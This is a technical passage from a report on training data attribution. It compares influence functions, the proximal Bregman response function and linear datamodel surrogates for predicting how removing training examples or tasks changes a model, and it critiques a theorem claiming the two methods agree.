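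**Linearization error** arises because the score follows a straight line where the true response is curved. In the original café example, the cake receipts had a score of −0.100 and a true effect of −0.122. All of that difference is linearization error, because the example has a single minimum, no damping, full convergence and an exact solution.

Solver error occurs when an approximate solver stops before finding the inverse-Hessian product. In the same café example, three steps of LiSSA with a step size of 0.05 and the exact Hessian give a score of −0.053 instead of −0.100.

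### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues combine the warm start, the damping and the correction for unfinished training into one objective. Let $W^s$ be the trained parameters, whether or not they are at a minimum, and let $m$ be the training example to remove. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is

$$W(\delta) = \arg\min_W \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f_W(x_i), f_{W^s}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \delta\,\ell_m(W) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W - W^s\rVert^2.$$

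The sum keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. It measures the change with the Bregman divergence

$$D_i(u, v) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(v) - \nabla \ell_i(v)^\top (u - v),$$

which is how far the loss at the new prediction $u$ lies above the straight line that touches the loss curve at the old prediction $v$. For the café's loss this is $\frac{1}{2}(u-v)^2$, so the price on the receipt drops out and only the change in the prediction matters. With squared error or cross-entropy, minimising the sum amounts to training on the model's own predictions as labels.

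The term $-\delta\,\ell_m(W)$ removes the example by lowering the objective as the loss on it rises. The example has its usual weight at $\delta = 0$ and no weight at $\delta = 1/N$. The last term is the spring. To apply the PBRF to a whole task, one can replace $\ell_m$ with the sum of the losses on the task's examples, as *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) does for groups.

This objective also gives a better justification for the damped Gauss–Newton matrix. At $\delta = 0$ the trained parameters are already a minimum, because both penalties are zero there. The slope of each divergence with respect to the predictions is also zero at that point, so the network's own curvature drops out of the second derivative. What remains is exactly $G + \lambda I$, and the derivation from the previous section gives

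$$\left.\frac{dW}{d\delta}\right|_{\delta=0} = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m(W^s).$$

Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix are compromises that make the calculation possible when the goal is to predict retraining, but they are part of the correct formula for the PBRF. The loss has to be convex in the network's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, but it doesn't have to be convex in the parameters, nor does the model have to be fully trained. For these reasons, Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the target for language models, and a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents it as a way to define influence without unrealistic assumptions.

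### Results for single deletions

For each model, Bae and colleagues chose 20 random training examples and deleted them one at a time. After each deletion, they retrained from a cold start and from a warm start, and also solved the PBRF. The cold starts used the original initial parameters and followed the original data order for as long as the original training had lasted. The influence scores came from LiSSA with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix. The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs before and after each step, so the units aren't comparable across rows.

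| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on cancer data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multilayer perceptron on clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20 on MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer on news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

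For the neural networks, nearly all of the mismatch arises because influence functions estimate a different, local quantity. The transformer is a partial exception because its linearization error is about a sixth the size of its proximity gap.

On MNIST, they also compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Model | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
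|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The retraining columns show no consistent relationship. With 20 deletions, unrelated numbers have a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty, so the −0.55 doesn't establish that the scores predict the opposite of retraining's effects. An appendix to the paper gives −0.10 for what seems to be the same comparison. The PBRF correlations are all high except LeNet's Spearman correlation, which is only 0.52.

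Some of this agreement is guaranteed, since the damped score is defined as the slope of the PBRF. The experiment also shows that a linear approximation is accurate enough for one example and that LiSSA estimates the slope well enough. A more natural local test is to continue training twice, once with the example and once without, and subtract the results. This cancels the effect of the extra training without tying the model to its old predictions. Bae and colleagues tried this on four datasets, using influence scores computed with the ordinary Hessian. The Pearson correlation was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for plain warm starts and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF.

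*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same subtraction as its standard and averages it over random data orders. Its results are less favourable to influence functions. Simple gradient similarity matched the effects of further training well at first, but the match got worse as training continued. Influence functions stayed accurate for longer but were never as accurate as gradient similarity at its best. So there is more than one local question to ask, and using the inverse Hessian isn't always the best way to answer it.

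The choice of question can change the answer even without approximation error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on images of clothing. Its loss has a single minimum, so they could compute each kind of influence accurately. Ranking the training examples by the effect of one extra training step gave an order almost unrelated to ranking them by the inverse-Hessian response. When they kept the question fixed, the approximate ranking got worse as the change in weight grew.

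The correlations above 0.9 are evidence about single examples only. Bae and colleagues found almost no linearization error on MNIST when they removed one example, but the error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew when they removed between 10% and 90% of the data. Removing one of seven equal tasks removes about 14% of the data, so a task score may be a poor estimate of the PBRF as well as of retraining.

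### Training as a random draw

Bae and colleagues compared individual training runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, object that the result of a training run depends on the random seed, so removing an example changes the distribution of possible models. In their view, an influence score describes the shift in that distribution. The shift in its mean is the leave-one-out effect as this report defines it, because $F$ is an average over seeds. Removing data can also change how much the results vary.

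They therefore explain the fragility results differently, arguing that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution so little that a few runs can't reveal it. They demonstrated this on a small network that predicts concrete strength. Individual predictions had a correlation near zero with the results of retraining, but when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual means approached 0.9, even though the original and retrained models used independent seeds.

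The predictions in that test came from unrolled differentiation, which takes the derivative through every training step, so the result doesn't show directly that influence functions would do as well. A theorem provides the connection. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after step $t$ change as example $k$ loses weight. Differentiating a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_t$, and averaging over random batches, gives

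$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta_t\Big(H_t\, r_t - \frac{1}{N}\nabla \ell_k(W_t)\Big).$$

The update has the same form as LiSSA's and stops changing $r$ when $Hr = \frac{1}{N}\nabla\ell_k$. If training settles at a minimum with an invertible Hessian, $r$ therefore ends at $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k$, which is the influence function's estimate of how removing the example moves the parameters.

The theorem doesn't require a convex loss or a single minimum. Each run has its own influence function, calculated at the minimum where that run ended. Shifting each trained model by its own estimate gives an approximate sample of the models that retraining without the example would produce. The proof assumes that learning rates shrink in a suitable way, that training settles quickly enough into a local minimum, and that the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions, where the Hessian is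 zero. The theorem doesn't determine how the model moves along those directions.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on the concrete data. As training went on, the correlation between the predictions of influence functions and unrolled differentiation rose to about 0.9, and it was higher with smaller learning rates. The flat directions contributed very little. This is good evidence for the theorem in small networks trained for a long time, but it doesn't remove the non-convergence gap for networks whose training stops early.

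They also looked at effects that don't show up in the average. On MNIST, they used influence functions to pick images whose removal, they predicted, would make a model's output vary less from run to run with little change in its mean, and retraining confirmed this. The examples that most affect the variance are mostly different from those that most affect the mean. When they removed random tenths of the data, the 10% of subsets with the largest effects on variance overlapped with the 10% with the largest effects on the mean by only 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST. In that broader test, only unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance well, so the success with the selected images may not generalise.

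Noise seems to explain part of the mismatch with retraining, but probably not all of it. For GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test with 50 single deletions and 50 paired seeds, 2,550 training runs in total. LoGRA, an influence method that compresses gradients, reached a correlation of 0.36 with the average effects, clearly better than chance but far from the 0.9 on the concrete data. Wang and colleagues' more accurate scores predicted the results of retraining on random halves of the data moderately well, which is evidence that the scores are related to retraining. Removing half the data has a larger, more easily detected effect than removing one example. Bae and colleagues retrained once per deletion, so their cold-start results can't show whether the mismatch arises because influence functions answer a different question or because the measurement is noisy.

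### Uses and limits of a local answer

Someone deciding which tasks to include in the next training run needs to know what a new model would be like, and the local answer can be badly misleading. In the café that sells coffee and cake together, the coffee receipts are the only evidence of what a coffee costs on its own. Retraining from scratch without them changes the model's estimate of that price from 3 to 3.50. Their influence score is still zero, because the model already fits them perfectly and their gradient is zero. Cutting their weight to a hundredth wouldn't reveal the problem either, because any weight above zero is enough to determine the price if training runs to the end. Averaging over seeds or using a better Hessian wouldn't help.

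Training in stages causes a similar difficulty. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* points out that influence functions ignore when an example appeared in training, so they are unsuitable for predicting the effect of removing first-stage data from a model that later trained on a second dataset. This case is common because most language models are pretrained and then fine-tuned.

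The local question makes more sense for someone who has only a finished model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few people could retrain it. Wei and colleagues argue that people in this situation should ask how sensitive the model is to an example, because they cannot go back and measure how much the example contributed.

Bae and colleagues answer the objection about usefulness by saying that many applications, such as finding wrong labels, don't need exact retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked every image by its effect on its own loss. Inspecting the top 20% by PBRF score found more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions also did much better than inspecting images at random. But random inspection was the only baseline. A mislabelled image tends to have a large gradient, so a much cruder score might find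 it too.

In their later experiment, which included other methods, Li, Zhao and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of the images in a CIFAR-10 training set, then ranked the images by their estimated harm to predictions on a clean set. When they measured harm by loss, 65% of the top tenth in LiSSA's ranking had wrong labels, compared with 54% for TracIn, which ignores curvature. When they used the model's raw score for the correct class instead, TracIn rose to 83% and LiSSA fell to 49%. Removing TracIn's top tenth and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the best version of LiSSA. A local score can therefore lead to a better model, but success at finding wrong labels is weak evidence that a method estimates the PBRF accurately. Finding wrong labels is also easier than choosing tasks, since a task can hurt another even when all its labels are correct.

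## The view that a linear model fitted to retrained subsets is enough

Instead of using influence functions, one can retrain a model on a limited number of task subsets and fit a linear model to the results. Li and colleagues do this for multitask learning, and in their experiments the linear model predicted the results for new subsets well enough to help choose which tasks to train on.

The procedure starts by drawing $M$ random subsets of the $K$ training tasks, training a model on each and recording its loss on the target task. The next step is to find the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_k$ that minimise

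$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(F(s^{(m)}) - \beta_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\, s_k^{(m)}\Big)^2,$$

where $s_k^{(m)}$ is 1 if subset $m$ contains task $k$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_k$ then serves as the score of task $k$. The fitted formula is a linear surrogate, because it stands in for $F$. To predict the loss for an untried subset, one adds the coefficients of its tasks to the intercept.

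Fitting a linear model to retrained subsets doesn't require gradients, a Hessian or a model that has reached a minimum. It also uses training runs efficiently, because each run provides information about every task. Suppose there are 50 tasks and 400 training runs. Leave-one-out testing allows about eight runs for each missing task. If each run instead trains on a random half of the tasks, about 200 runs include any given task and about 200 leave it out, so comparing the two groups averages away much more of the noise from random seeds.

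### From single examples to tasks

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) developed the method for single training examples. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This was feasible because each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one processor. They used the same classifiers to fit a separate surrogate, with 50,000 coefficients, for each test image. They predicted the margin instead of the loss. The margin is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They also penalised large coefficients, which pushes many to exactly zero. A surrogate fitted to 10,000 classifiers with this penalty predicted better than one fitted to all 300,000 without it.

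On new random halves of the training set, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 classifiers per subset. Pooling many test images inflates this correlation, because easy images have large margins whatever the training set. But the relationship was also close to linear for the individual images plotted.

The coefficients also helped find influential data. For each of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues used them to search for a small set of training images whose removal would make classifiers mislabel the test image. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough. The best of the other methods they tried, which included influence functions and TracIn, required removing more than 600 to reach the same fraction. Even so, they wrote that they had "very little justification" for expecting a linear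 formula to capture neural network training.

Li and colleagues apply the method to whole tasks. Every run includes the target task's data and a random subset of source tasks. The tasks share an encoder, which turns each input into a vector, but each task has its own prediction layer. All subsets used for a fit are the same size, between 3 and 15 tasks in most experiments.

Because every subset has the same number of tasks, only the differences between scores are informative. With five tasks per subset, for example, adding 0.1 to each coefficient and subtracting 0.5 from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. Li and colleagues omit the intercept, so the coefficients absorb the average loss, and a score of zero no longer separates helpful tasks from harmful ones. The difference between two tasks' scores is roughly the difference between the average losses of the subsets that contain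 each task.

### How many subsets it takes

Li and colleagues prove that, for subsets of a fixed size, the number of subsets needed to estimate the coefficients accurately grows in proportion to $K \log^2 K$, where $K$ is the number of tasks. This growth is almost linear. In their experiments, $8K$ subsets were enough. For 20 tasks, that is 160 training runs, compared with more than a million to try every combination.

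The number of subsets the theorem calls for grows with the fourth power of the subset size, so doubling the size multiplies that number by 16. The theorem also guarantees only that the procedure finds the best linear surrogate, which will still predict badly if $F$ is far from linear.

A surrogate could allow for interactions by adding a term $\beta_{jk}s_js_k$ for each pair of tasks. Li and colleagues leave these terms out because the number of subsets needed would then grow with $K^2$, which they consider infeasible for 100 tasks or more. With 164 tasks, there are 13,366 pairs. This is a strong practical reason to omit the terms when there are many tasks, but a weaker one when there are few, since 20 tasks have only 190 pairs. It also doesn't show that the interactions are small.

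They compared their method with an exhaustive search over pairs. For each of six target tasks, they trained a model on every one of the 1,225 pairs of its 50 source tasks and picked the best pair. The sets chosen by the linear surrogate gave accuracy 1.21 percentage points higher on average. This suggests that looking beyond pairs is worthwhile when choosing tasks, but it doesn't test whether adding pairwise terms would improve the surrogate.

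Fitting the surrogate took up to 145 hours on one graphics card, but not every run has to be a full training run. On a dataset about chemicals and diseases, Li and colleagues used 40% of the data and stopped after 20% of the usual epochs. This cut the total time from 38 hours to 3 and lowered the final model's score only from 61.2 to 60.8.

### Predicting negative transfer

Li and colleagues found both positive and negative transfer among 51 classification tasks from US census data. Each task is to predict whether people in one state earn more than \$50,000. For four target tasks, they fitted surrogates to 400 subsets, each containing five source tasks. They then used the surrogates to predict whether training with new subsets would do better or worse than training on the target task alone.

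Li and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases found and has a maximum of 1. The surrogates averaged 0.82 on the four census targets and 0.8 on ten text-classification and language targets. They also tried task-affinity measures, which test source tasks one at a time and average the results to make predictions for larger sets. They report that the surrogates' F1 scores were four times as high as those of the task-affinity measures.

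The surrogates also ranked subsets well, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.8 between predicted and actual results across 16 target tasks. The remaining squared error was close to the variance between random seeds, so interactions between training tasks probably contributed little in these experiments.

However, Li and colleagues fitted the surrogates to the negative of the margin, and the correlation depends heavily on which outcome is used. On two census targets, the Spearman correlation averaged 0.86 for the margin, 0.61 for the cross-entropy loss and 0.34 for accuracy. The average of 0.8 is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a linear surrogate predicts loss.

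*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation, which is that probabilities level off near 1 while margins can keep growing. Suppose each of two tasks adds 3 to the log-odds of the correct answer, starting from zero. The first raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.95, but the second raises it only from 0.95 to 0.998. The tasks therefore interact when the outcome is a probability, even though their effects on the log-odds add exactly.

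### Choosing tasks with a threshold

A linear surrogate makes it easy to choose the best subset because each task's contribution to the prediction doesn't depend on which other tasks are in the subset. Li and colleagues keep every source task whose score is below a threshold $\gamma$. They try values of $\gamma$ from −0.5 to 0.5 and pick the one that performs best on the target task's validation data.

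They also prove that a suitable threshold exists in a simplified setting where every task is a linear regression, and the true parameters are close to the target's for "good" tasks and far away for "bad" ones. With enough data and subsets, there is at least a 99% probability that all the good tasks score below the threshold and all the bad ones score above it.

The largest test involved weak supervision, in which simple programs called labelling functions label text. Their labels are often wrong and can contradict each other. Li and colleagues treated each function as a source task and correct classification as the target task. On the Semeval dataset, which has 164 labelling functions, training on all of them gave an accuracy of 89.0%. Using the threshold rule to drop four functions raised accuracy to 93.5%. The best competing method reached 89.9%.

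Selecting functions gave an average gain of 6.4 points across five such datasets. More than half of the total gain came from TREC, where accuracy rose from 64.1% to 81.8%. On the two datasets where Li and colleagues checked, the rule mostly kept the functions with more accurate labels. That is useful, but choosing among tasks with correct labels may be harder.

A second test used 25 language datasets with ordinary labels. For five target tasks, the rule usually kept only three or four of the other 24 datasets. The results were 5.4 points better on average than training on everything. In both tests, the surrogate only had to rank the tasks well enough to find a good set, which is easier than predicting the size of every effect. On Semeval, Li and colleagues fitted the surrogate to subsets of 15 functions, then used it to choose a set of 160.

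### What the coefficients mean

Saunshi and colleagues work out what a linear surrogate estimates when each task enters a subset independently with probability $p$ and there are enough subsets to find the best linear fit. Each coefficient is the average effect of adding that task to a random subset of the others. The remaining error is the combined weight of all interactions among two or more tasks.

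To state this in symbols, define for each set of tasks $A$ the function

$$\phi_A(s) = \prod_{k \in A} \frac{s_k - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

with $\phi_\emptyset = 1$. Any $F$ can be written as $F(s) = \sum_A c_A\, \phi_A(s)$. The terms in which $A$ has one task are the separate effects, and the terms with two or more tasks are interactions. The theorem is that the best linear surrogate has

$$\beta_k = \mathbb{E}\big[F(s \text{ with } s_k = 1) - F(s \text{ with } s_k = 0)\big] = \frac{c_{\{k\}}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

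and its mean squared error is

$$\sum_{|A| \ge 2} c_A^2.$$

The proof relies on the functions $\phi_A$ being uncorrelated over random subsets, each with a mean square of 1. The squared error of any linear surrogate is therefore a sum with one part for each set $A$. Matching the coefficients for the constant and the single tasks makes their parts zero, but a linear surrogate has no terms that could reduce the parts for larger sets.

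With the cooking and French courses, the loss is 0 if both are included and 1 otherwise. When $p = 1/2$, all four subsets are equally likely. Adding the French course lowers the loss by 1 if the cooking course is included and has no effect otherwise, so its average effect is −0.5. The cooking course has the same average effect. The best intercept for the linear model is 1.25.

| Courses | Loss | Linear prediction | Error |
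|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| French only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Cooking only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The mean squared error is 0.0625. The interaction between the courses is −1, so $c_{\{1,2\}} = p(1-p) \times (-1) = -0.25$, and its square is also 0.0625. Retraining on more subsets can't reduce this error.

Heidari and colleagues found the same limit in a larger experiment with 24 training groups that either duplicate or depend on each other. Doubling the number of subsets from 512 to 1,024 reduced the linear surrogate's normalised error only from 0.687 to 0.669. With pairwise terms added, the same doubling reduced the error from 0.467 to 0.348.

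The coefficients also depend on how large the subsets are. These are the figures for the two courses at different values of $p$:

| Chance of including each course | Coefficient of each course | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 5% |

As $p$ approaches 1, the coefficient approaches the leave-one-out effect of −1. The surrogate fits very well at $p = 0.9$, even though neither course helps without the other, because random subsets rarely leave out both. A good fit on large subsets is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate will fit small ones.

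Smaller subsets can reveal effects that leave-one-out retraining misses. The two French courses for someone who already cooks have leave-one-out effects of zero, but at $p = 1/2$ each has a coefficient of −0.5, because it helps whenever the other is missing. Ilyas and colleagues make the same point about a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the training set contains many similar photographs, removing any one of them hardly matters, so large subsets may give them all coefficients near zero. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, so the surrogate can divide the effect among the photographs. But smaller subsets can also hide the importance of a few rare examples.

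Before machine learning used this mathematics, game theorists had shown that at $p = 1/2$ the coefficients equal the Banzhaf index, a measure of each player's power in a coalition. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, extended the result to other inclusion probabilities, including probabilities that differ between players. In machine learning, *Data Banzhaf* (2022) adds a reason to prefer $p = 1/2$. The index gives every subset equal weight, so errors in a few training results affect it less than they affect measures that depend heavily on particular subsets, such as the leave-one-out effect.

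Zhang and colleagues prove a link between the coefficients and influence functions, which underlies their objection to both.

### Why linear fits often work

The theorem identifies the error but doesn't explain why it is often small. Saunshi and colleagues' explanation is noise stability, meaning that the outcome changes little when part of the training set changes. Take a random training set $s$, and make a second one, $s'$, by redrawing each item's inclusion with probability $1-\rho$. At $\rho = 1$ the two sets are identical, and at $\rho = 0$ they are unrelated. The noise stability of $F$ is

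$$h(\rho) = \mathbb{E}[F(s)F(s')] = B_0 + \rho B_1 + \rho^2 B_2 + \dots$$

Here $B_0$ is the square of the average outcome, $B_1$ is the weight of the separate effects, and $B_j$ is the weight of interactions among $j$ items. An interaction among $j$ items counts less as $j$ grows because redrawing any one of them disrupts it. This gives an upper limit on the share of interactions:

$$\frac{B_2 + B_3 + \dots}{B_0 + B_1 + B_2 + \dots} \le \frac{1 - h(\rho)/h(1)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

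So if $h(\rho)$ is close to $h(1)$ for a small $\rho$, interactions must be a small share of the total. Saunshi and colleagues expect this to be common, because two large training sets from the same source should produce models that behave similarly on test data, even if the sets only partly overlap. This seems less plausible for a handful of very different tasks, because redrawing one could remove the only source of a skill.

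The total in this formula also includes $B_0$, so a function that hardly changes counts as a good linear fit. In the dinner example, the unexplained error is 33% of the variance in the loss but only 8% of $h(1)$. If $h(\rho)/h(1)$ is above 0.9 at $\rho = 0.2$ or lower, $B_0$ must make up at least 87% of the total. High noise stability can therefore mean that the choice of data barely affects the outcome, rather than that the effects add up.

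Noise stability can also be used to estimate the error without fitting a surrogate. One measures $h(\rho)$ at a few values of $\rho$ and fits a polynomial to the results. Its first two coefficients estimate $B_0$ and $B_1$, and subtracting them from $h(1)$ gives an estimate of the total weight of all interactions. Estimating this weight to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ training runs, regardless of the number of items, whereas fitting a surrogate to $N$ items can take on the order of $N/\varepsilon^2$.

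Saunshi and colleagues tried this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They trained 36,000 classifiers on random halves of 10,000 training images, using 600 pairs of related subsets for each of three values of $\rho$ and ten seeds for each subset. They reused these classifiers for every test image. The estimated share of interactions was below 0.1 for almost half of the test images. The estimates were somewhat noisy, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 between those based on different values of $\rho$.

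The linear fit was best for images that the classifiers usually got confidently right or confidently wrong, and much worse for images near the boundary between classes. Saunshi and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but it is probably due partly to how they measure fit. Images near the boundary have an average margin close to zero, so $B_0$ is small and the same amount of interaction makes up a larger share of the total.

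The test is most useful when there are thousands of training examples. Ignoring constant factors, it takes fewer runs than fitting a surrogate only when $N$ is greater than $1/\varepsilon$, which is 20 items for an accuracy of 0.05. With a few dozen tasks, it saves few runs. Fitting the surrogate and checking it on held-out subsets also measures the error directly.

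## The critique that influence functions and linear surrogates share the same blind spot

Influence functions and linear surrogates both give each task a single score, and both predict the effect of removing several tasks by adding up their scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scores themselves are also approximately equal. If so, fitting a linear surrogate to hundreds of retrained models would provide much the same information as computing one derivative, and neither method would reveal how tasks interact.

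Both methods are additive. Heidari and colleagues point out that summing any fixed list of scores gives an additive predictor, whether the scores come from influence functions, TracIn, TRAK or MAGIC. Even leave-one-out effects measured by retraining have this limitation. The claim that the two methods produce the same numbers is much stronger, and the theorem behind it proves less than it seems to.

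Additive scores remain popular because they are convenient. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that researchers can compute them once for a test query and reuse them for groups of any size, since the most influential group of $M$ examples is the $M$ examples with the highest scores. But additive scores give full credit to each near-duplicate.

### The theorem

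Write $g = \nabla F(\mathbf{1})$ for the slopes of $F$ at the full task set, which are the influence scores. Zhang and colleagues approximate $F$ near that point by

$$F(s) \approx F(\mathbf{1}) + g^\top (s - \mathbf{1}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(s - \mathbf{1})^\top H_s\,(s - \mathbf{1}).$$

The matrix $H_s$ contains the second derivatives of $F$ with respect to the task weights. It has one row per task, unlike the Hessian $H$ of the training loss, which has one row per model parameter. An off-diagonal entry $h_{jk}$ measures how the slope for task $k$ changes as task $j$ gains weight. In this approximation, $h_{jk}$ equals the interaction between the two tasks when all the others are present. A diagonal entry $h_{kk}$ measures how the slope for task $k$ changes as task $k$ itself gains weight.

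Suppose each task enters a subset independently with probability $p$, and a researcher fits a linear surrogate to the results of training on $m$ such subsets. Proposition 3.1 in the paper by Zhang and colleagues is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted coefficients satisfy

$$\hat\beta = g + (p-1)H_s\mathbf{1} + \frac{1-2p}{2}\,\text{diag}(H_s) + \text{error},$$

where the length of the error vector is at most a constant times

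$$\frac{c_3 K^{3/2}}{p} + \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $c_3$ bounds the third derivatives of $F$. The coefficients are the influence scores plus two biases that depend on the interactions and on subset size. The remaining error comes from higher-order effects and from training on a limited number of subsets.

Corollary 3.2 adds the assumption that $H_s$ is small. If its largest singular value is at most $c_2$, then

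$$\lVert \hat\beta - g \rVert \le c_2\left(\sqrt{K} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \text{the same two kinds of error}.$$

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two methods agree when $c_2$ and $c_3$ are small and there are enough subsets. They support this with the breast-cancer test described earlier, in which the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.96.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from the best linear fit when the number of subsets is unlimited. At the minimum of the squared error, the coefficients satisfy

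$$\text{Cov}[s_k, F] = \sum_{j} \beta_j\, \text{Cov}[s_k, s_j].$$

Because tasks enter independently, every covariance on the right is zero except the one with $j = k$. Each coefficient can therefore be found separately:

$$\beta_k = \frac{\text{Cov}[s_k, F(s)]}{\text{Var}[s_k]}, \qquad \text{Var}[s_k] = p(1-p).$$

The next step is to substitute the expansion of $F$. The constant $F(\mathbf{1})$ has no covariance with anything, and the linear part contributes exactly $g_k$. For the quadratic part, the proof splits the distance from the full set into a random part and a fixed part:

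$$s - \mathbf{1} = (s - p\mathbf{1}) + (p-1)\mathbf{1}.$$

The product of the random and fixed parts contributes $(p-1)\sum_j h_{kj}$. This is the first bias, and it arises because the average subset contains only a fraction $p$ of the tasks, while the influence scores are slopes at the full set. The square of the random part contributes the second bias. The terms for different tasks cancel, leaving

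$$\frac{h_{kk}}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[(s_k-p)^3]}{p(1-p)} = \frac{h_{kk}}{2}(1-2p).$$

This is zero at $p = 1/2$, where inclusion and exclusion are equally likely. The last step is a standard bound on how far a fit to $m$ subsets can be from the best fit. The bound treats each value of $F$ as exact, so it leaves out the noise from random seeds.

The result is easier to interpret after collecting the terms for each task:

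$$\beta_k \approx \underbrace{g_k - \tfrac{1}{2}h_{kk}}_{\text{leave-one-out effect}} - (1-p)\sum_{j \ne k} h_{kj}.$$

To second order, the coefficient is the leave-one-out effect minus the task's interactions with other tasks, where each interaction is weighted by the chance that the other task is missing. So even when $p$ is close to 1, the coefficient differs from the influence score unless $h_{kk}$ is also negligible.

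The independence assumption fails in some of the paper's experiments. Zhang and colleagues draw subsets of exactly 4 examples out of 50 for the tests on in-context learning, in which examples appear in a language model's prompt, and exactly 7 tasks out of 10 for the reinforcement-learning tests. When the subset size is fixed, including one task makes the others less likely to appear, so each coefficient no longer depends on just one covariance and one variance. Subsets of 4 out of 50 are also very far from the full set around which the theorem expands $F$.

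### What happens when all the weights are multiplied by the same number

As in the café example, multiplying every task weight by the same number leaves the trained model unchanged. Because the training loss here divides by the sum of the weights, this is true even if training stops early or uses weight decay. For any positive number $c$,

$$F(cs) = F(s).$$

This simple fact changes the meaning of the theorem. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$, and then setting $c = 1$, gives

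$$s^\top \nabla F(s) = 0.$$

At the full set, this is the familiar rule that influence scores add up to zero. Differentiating again, this time with respect to the weights $s$, gives

$$\nabla F(s) + \nabla^2 F(s)\,s = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad H_s\mathbf{1} = -g.$$

The row sums of the interaction matrix are therefore the influence scores with the opposite sign. Substituting this into Proposition 3.1 turns the first bias into $(1-p)g$, and the coefficients become

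$$\hat\beta \approx (2-p)\,g + \frac{1-2p}{2}\,\text{diag}(H_s).$$

So the first bias makes the influence scores larger without changing their order. At $p = 1/2$ the second bias vanishes, and to this order of approximation the linear surrogate is 1.5 times the influence vector, however large the interactions are.

The consequence for Corollary 3.2 is less favourable. Because $g = -H_s\mathbf{1}$, and the all-ones vector has length $\sqrt{K}$,

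$$\lVert g \rVert \le c_2\sqrt{K} < c_2\left(\sqrt{K} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The corollary's bound can't show that the two methods agree, because it allows the surrogate to differ from the influence scores by more than the length of the influence vector. Even a surrogate whose coefficients were all zero would satisfy it. Making $c_2$ smaller doesn't help, because the influence scores shrink with it. If $H_s$ were exactly zero, all the influence scores would be zero too.

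The corollary's proof also has a small slip. It bounds the length of $\text{diag}(H_s)$ by $c_2$, but a vector with $K$ entries of that size has length $c_2\sqrt{K}$. This doesn't change the result for $p \ge 1/4$, because the two biases together are still at most $c_2\sqrt{K}$.

The same problem affects the higher-order error in Proposition 3.1. Differentiating the scaling rule once more shows that the third derivatives, summed over one of their three indices, equal $-2H_s$. If $c_3$ bounds the third derivatives in the way the proof uses it, then $\lVert g \rVert \le c_3K/2$. The error term $c_3K^{3/2}/p$ is therefore at least $2\sqrt{K}/p$ times the length of the influence vector, before multiplying by the unstated constant. Assuming that $c_3$ is small again means assuming that the tasks have little effect.

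### A better argument for agreement

The two methods can still agree closely, and the scaling rule helps explain when. Since $F(cs) = F(s)$, the slopes at the point where every weight is $p$ are exactly

$$\nabla F(p\mathbf{1}) = \frac{1}{p}\,g.$$

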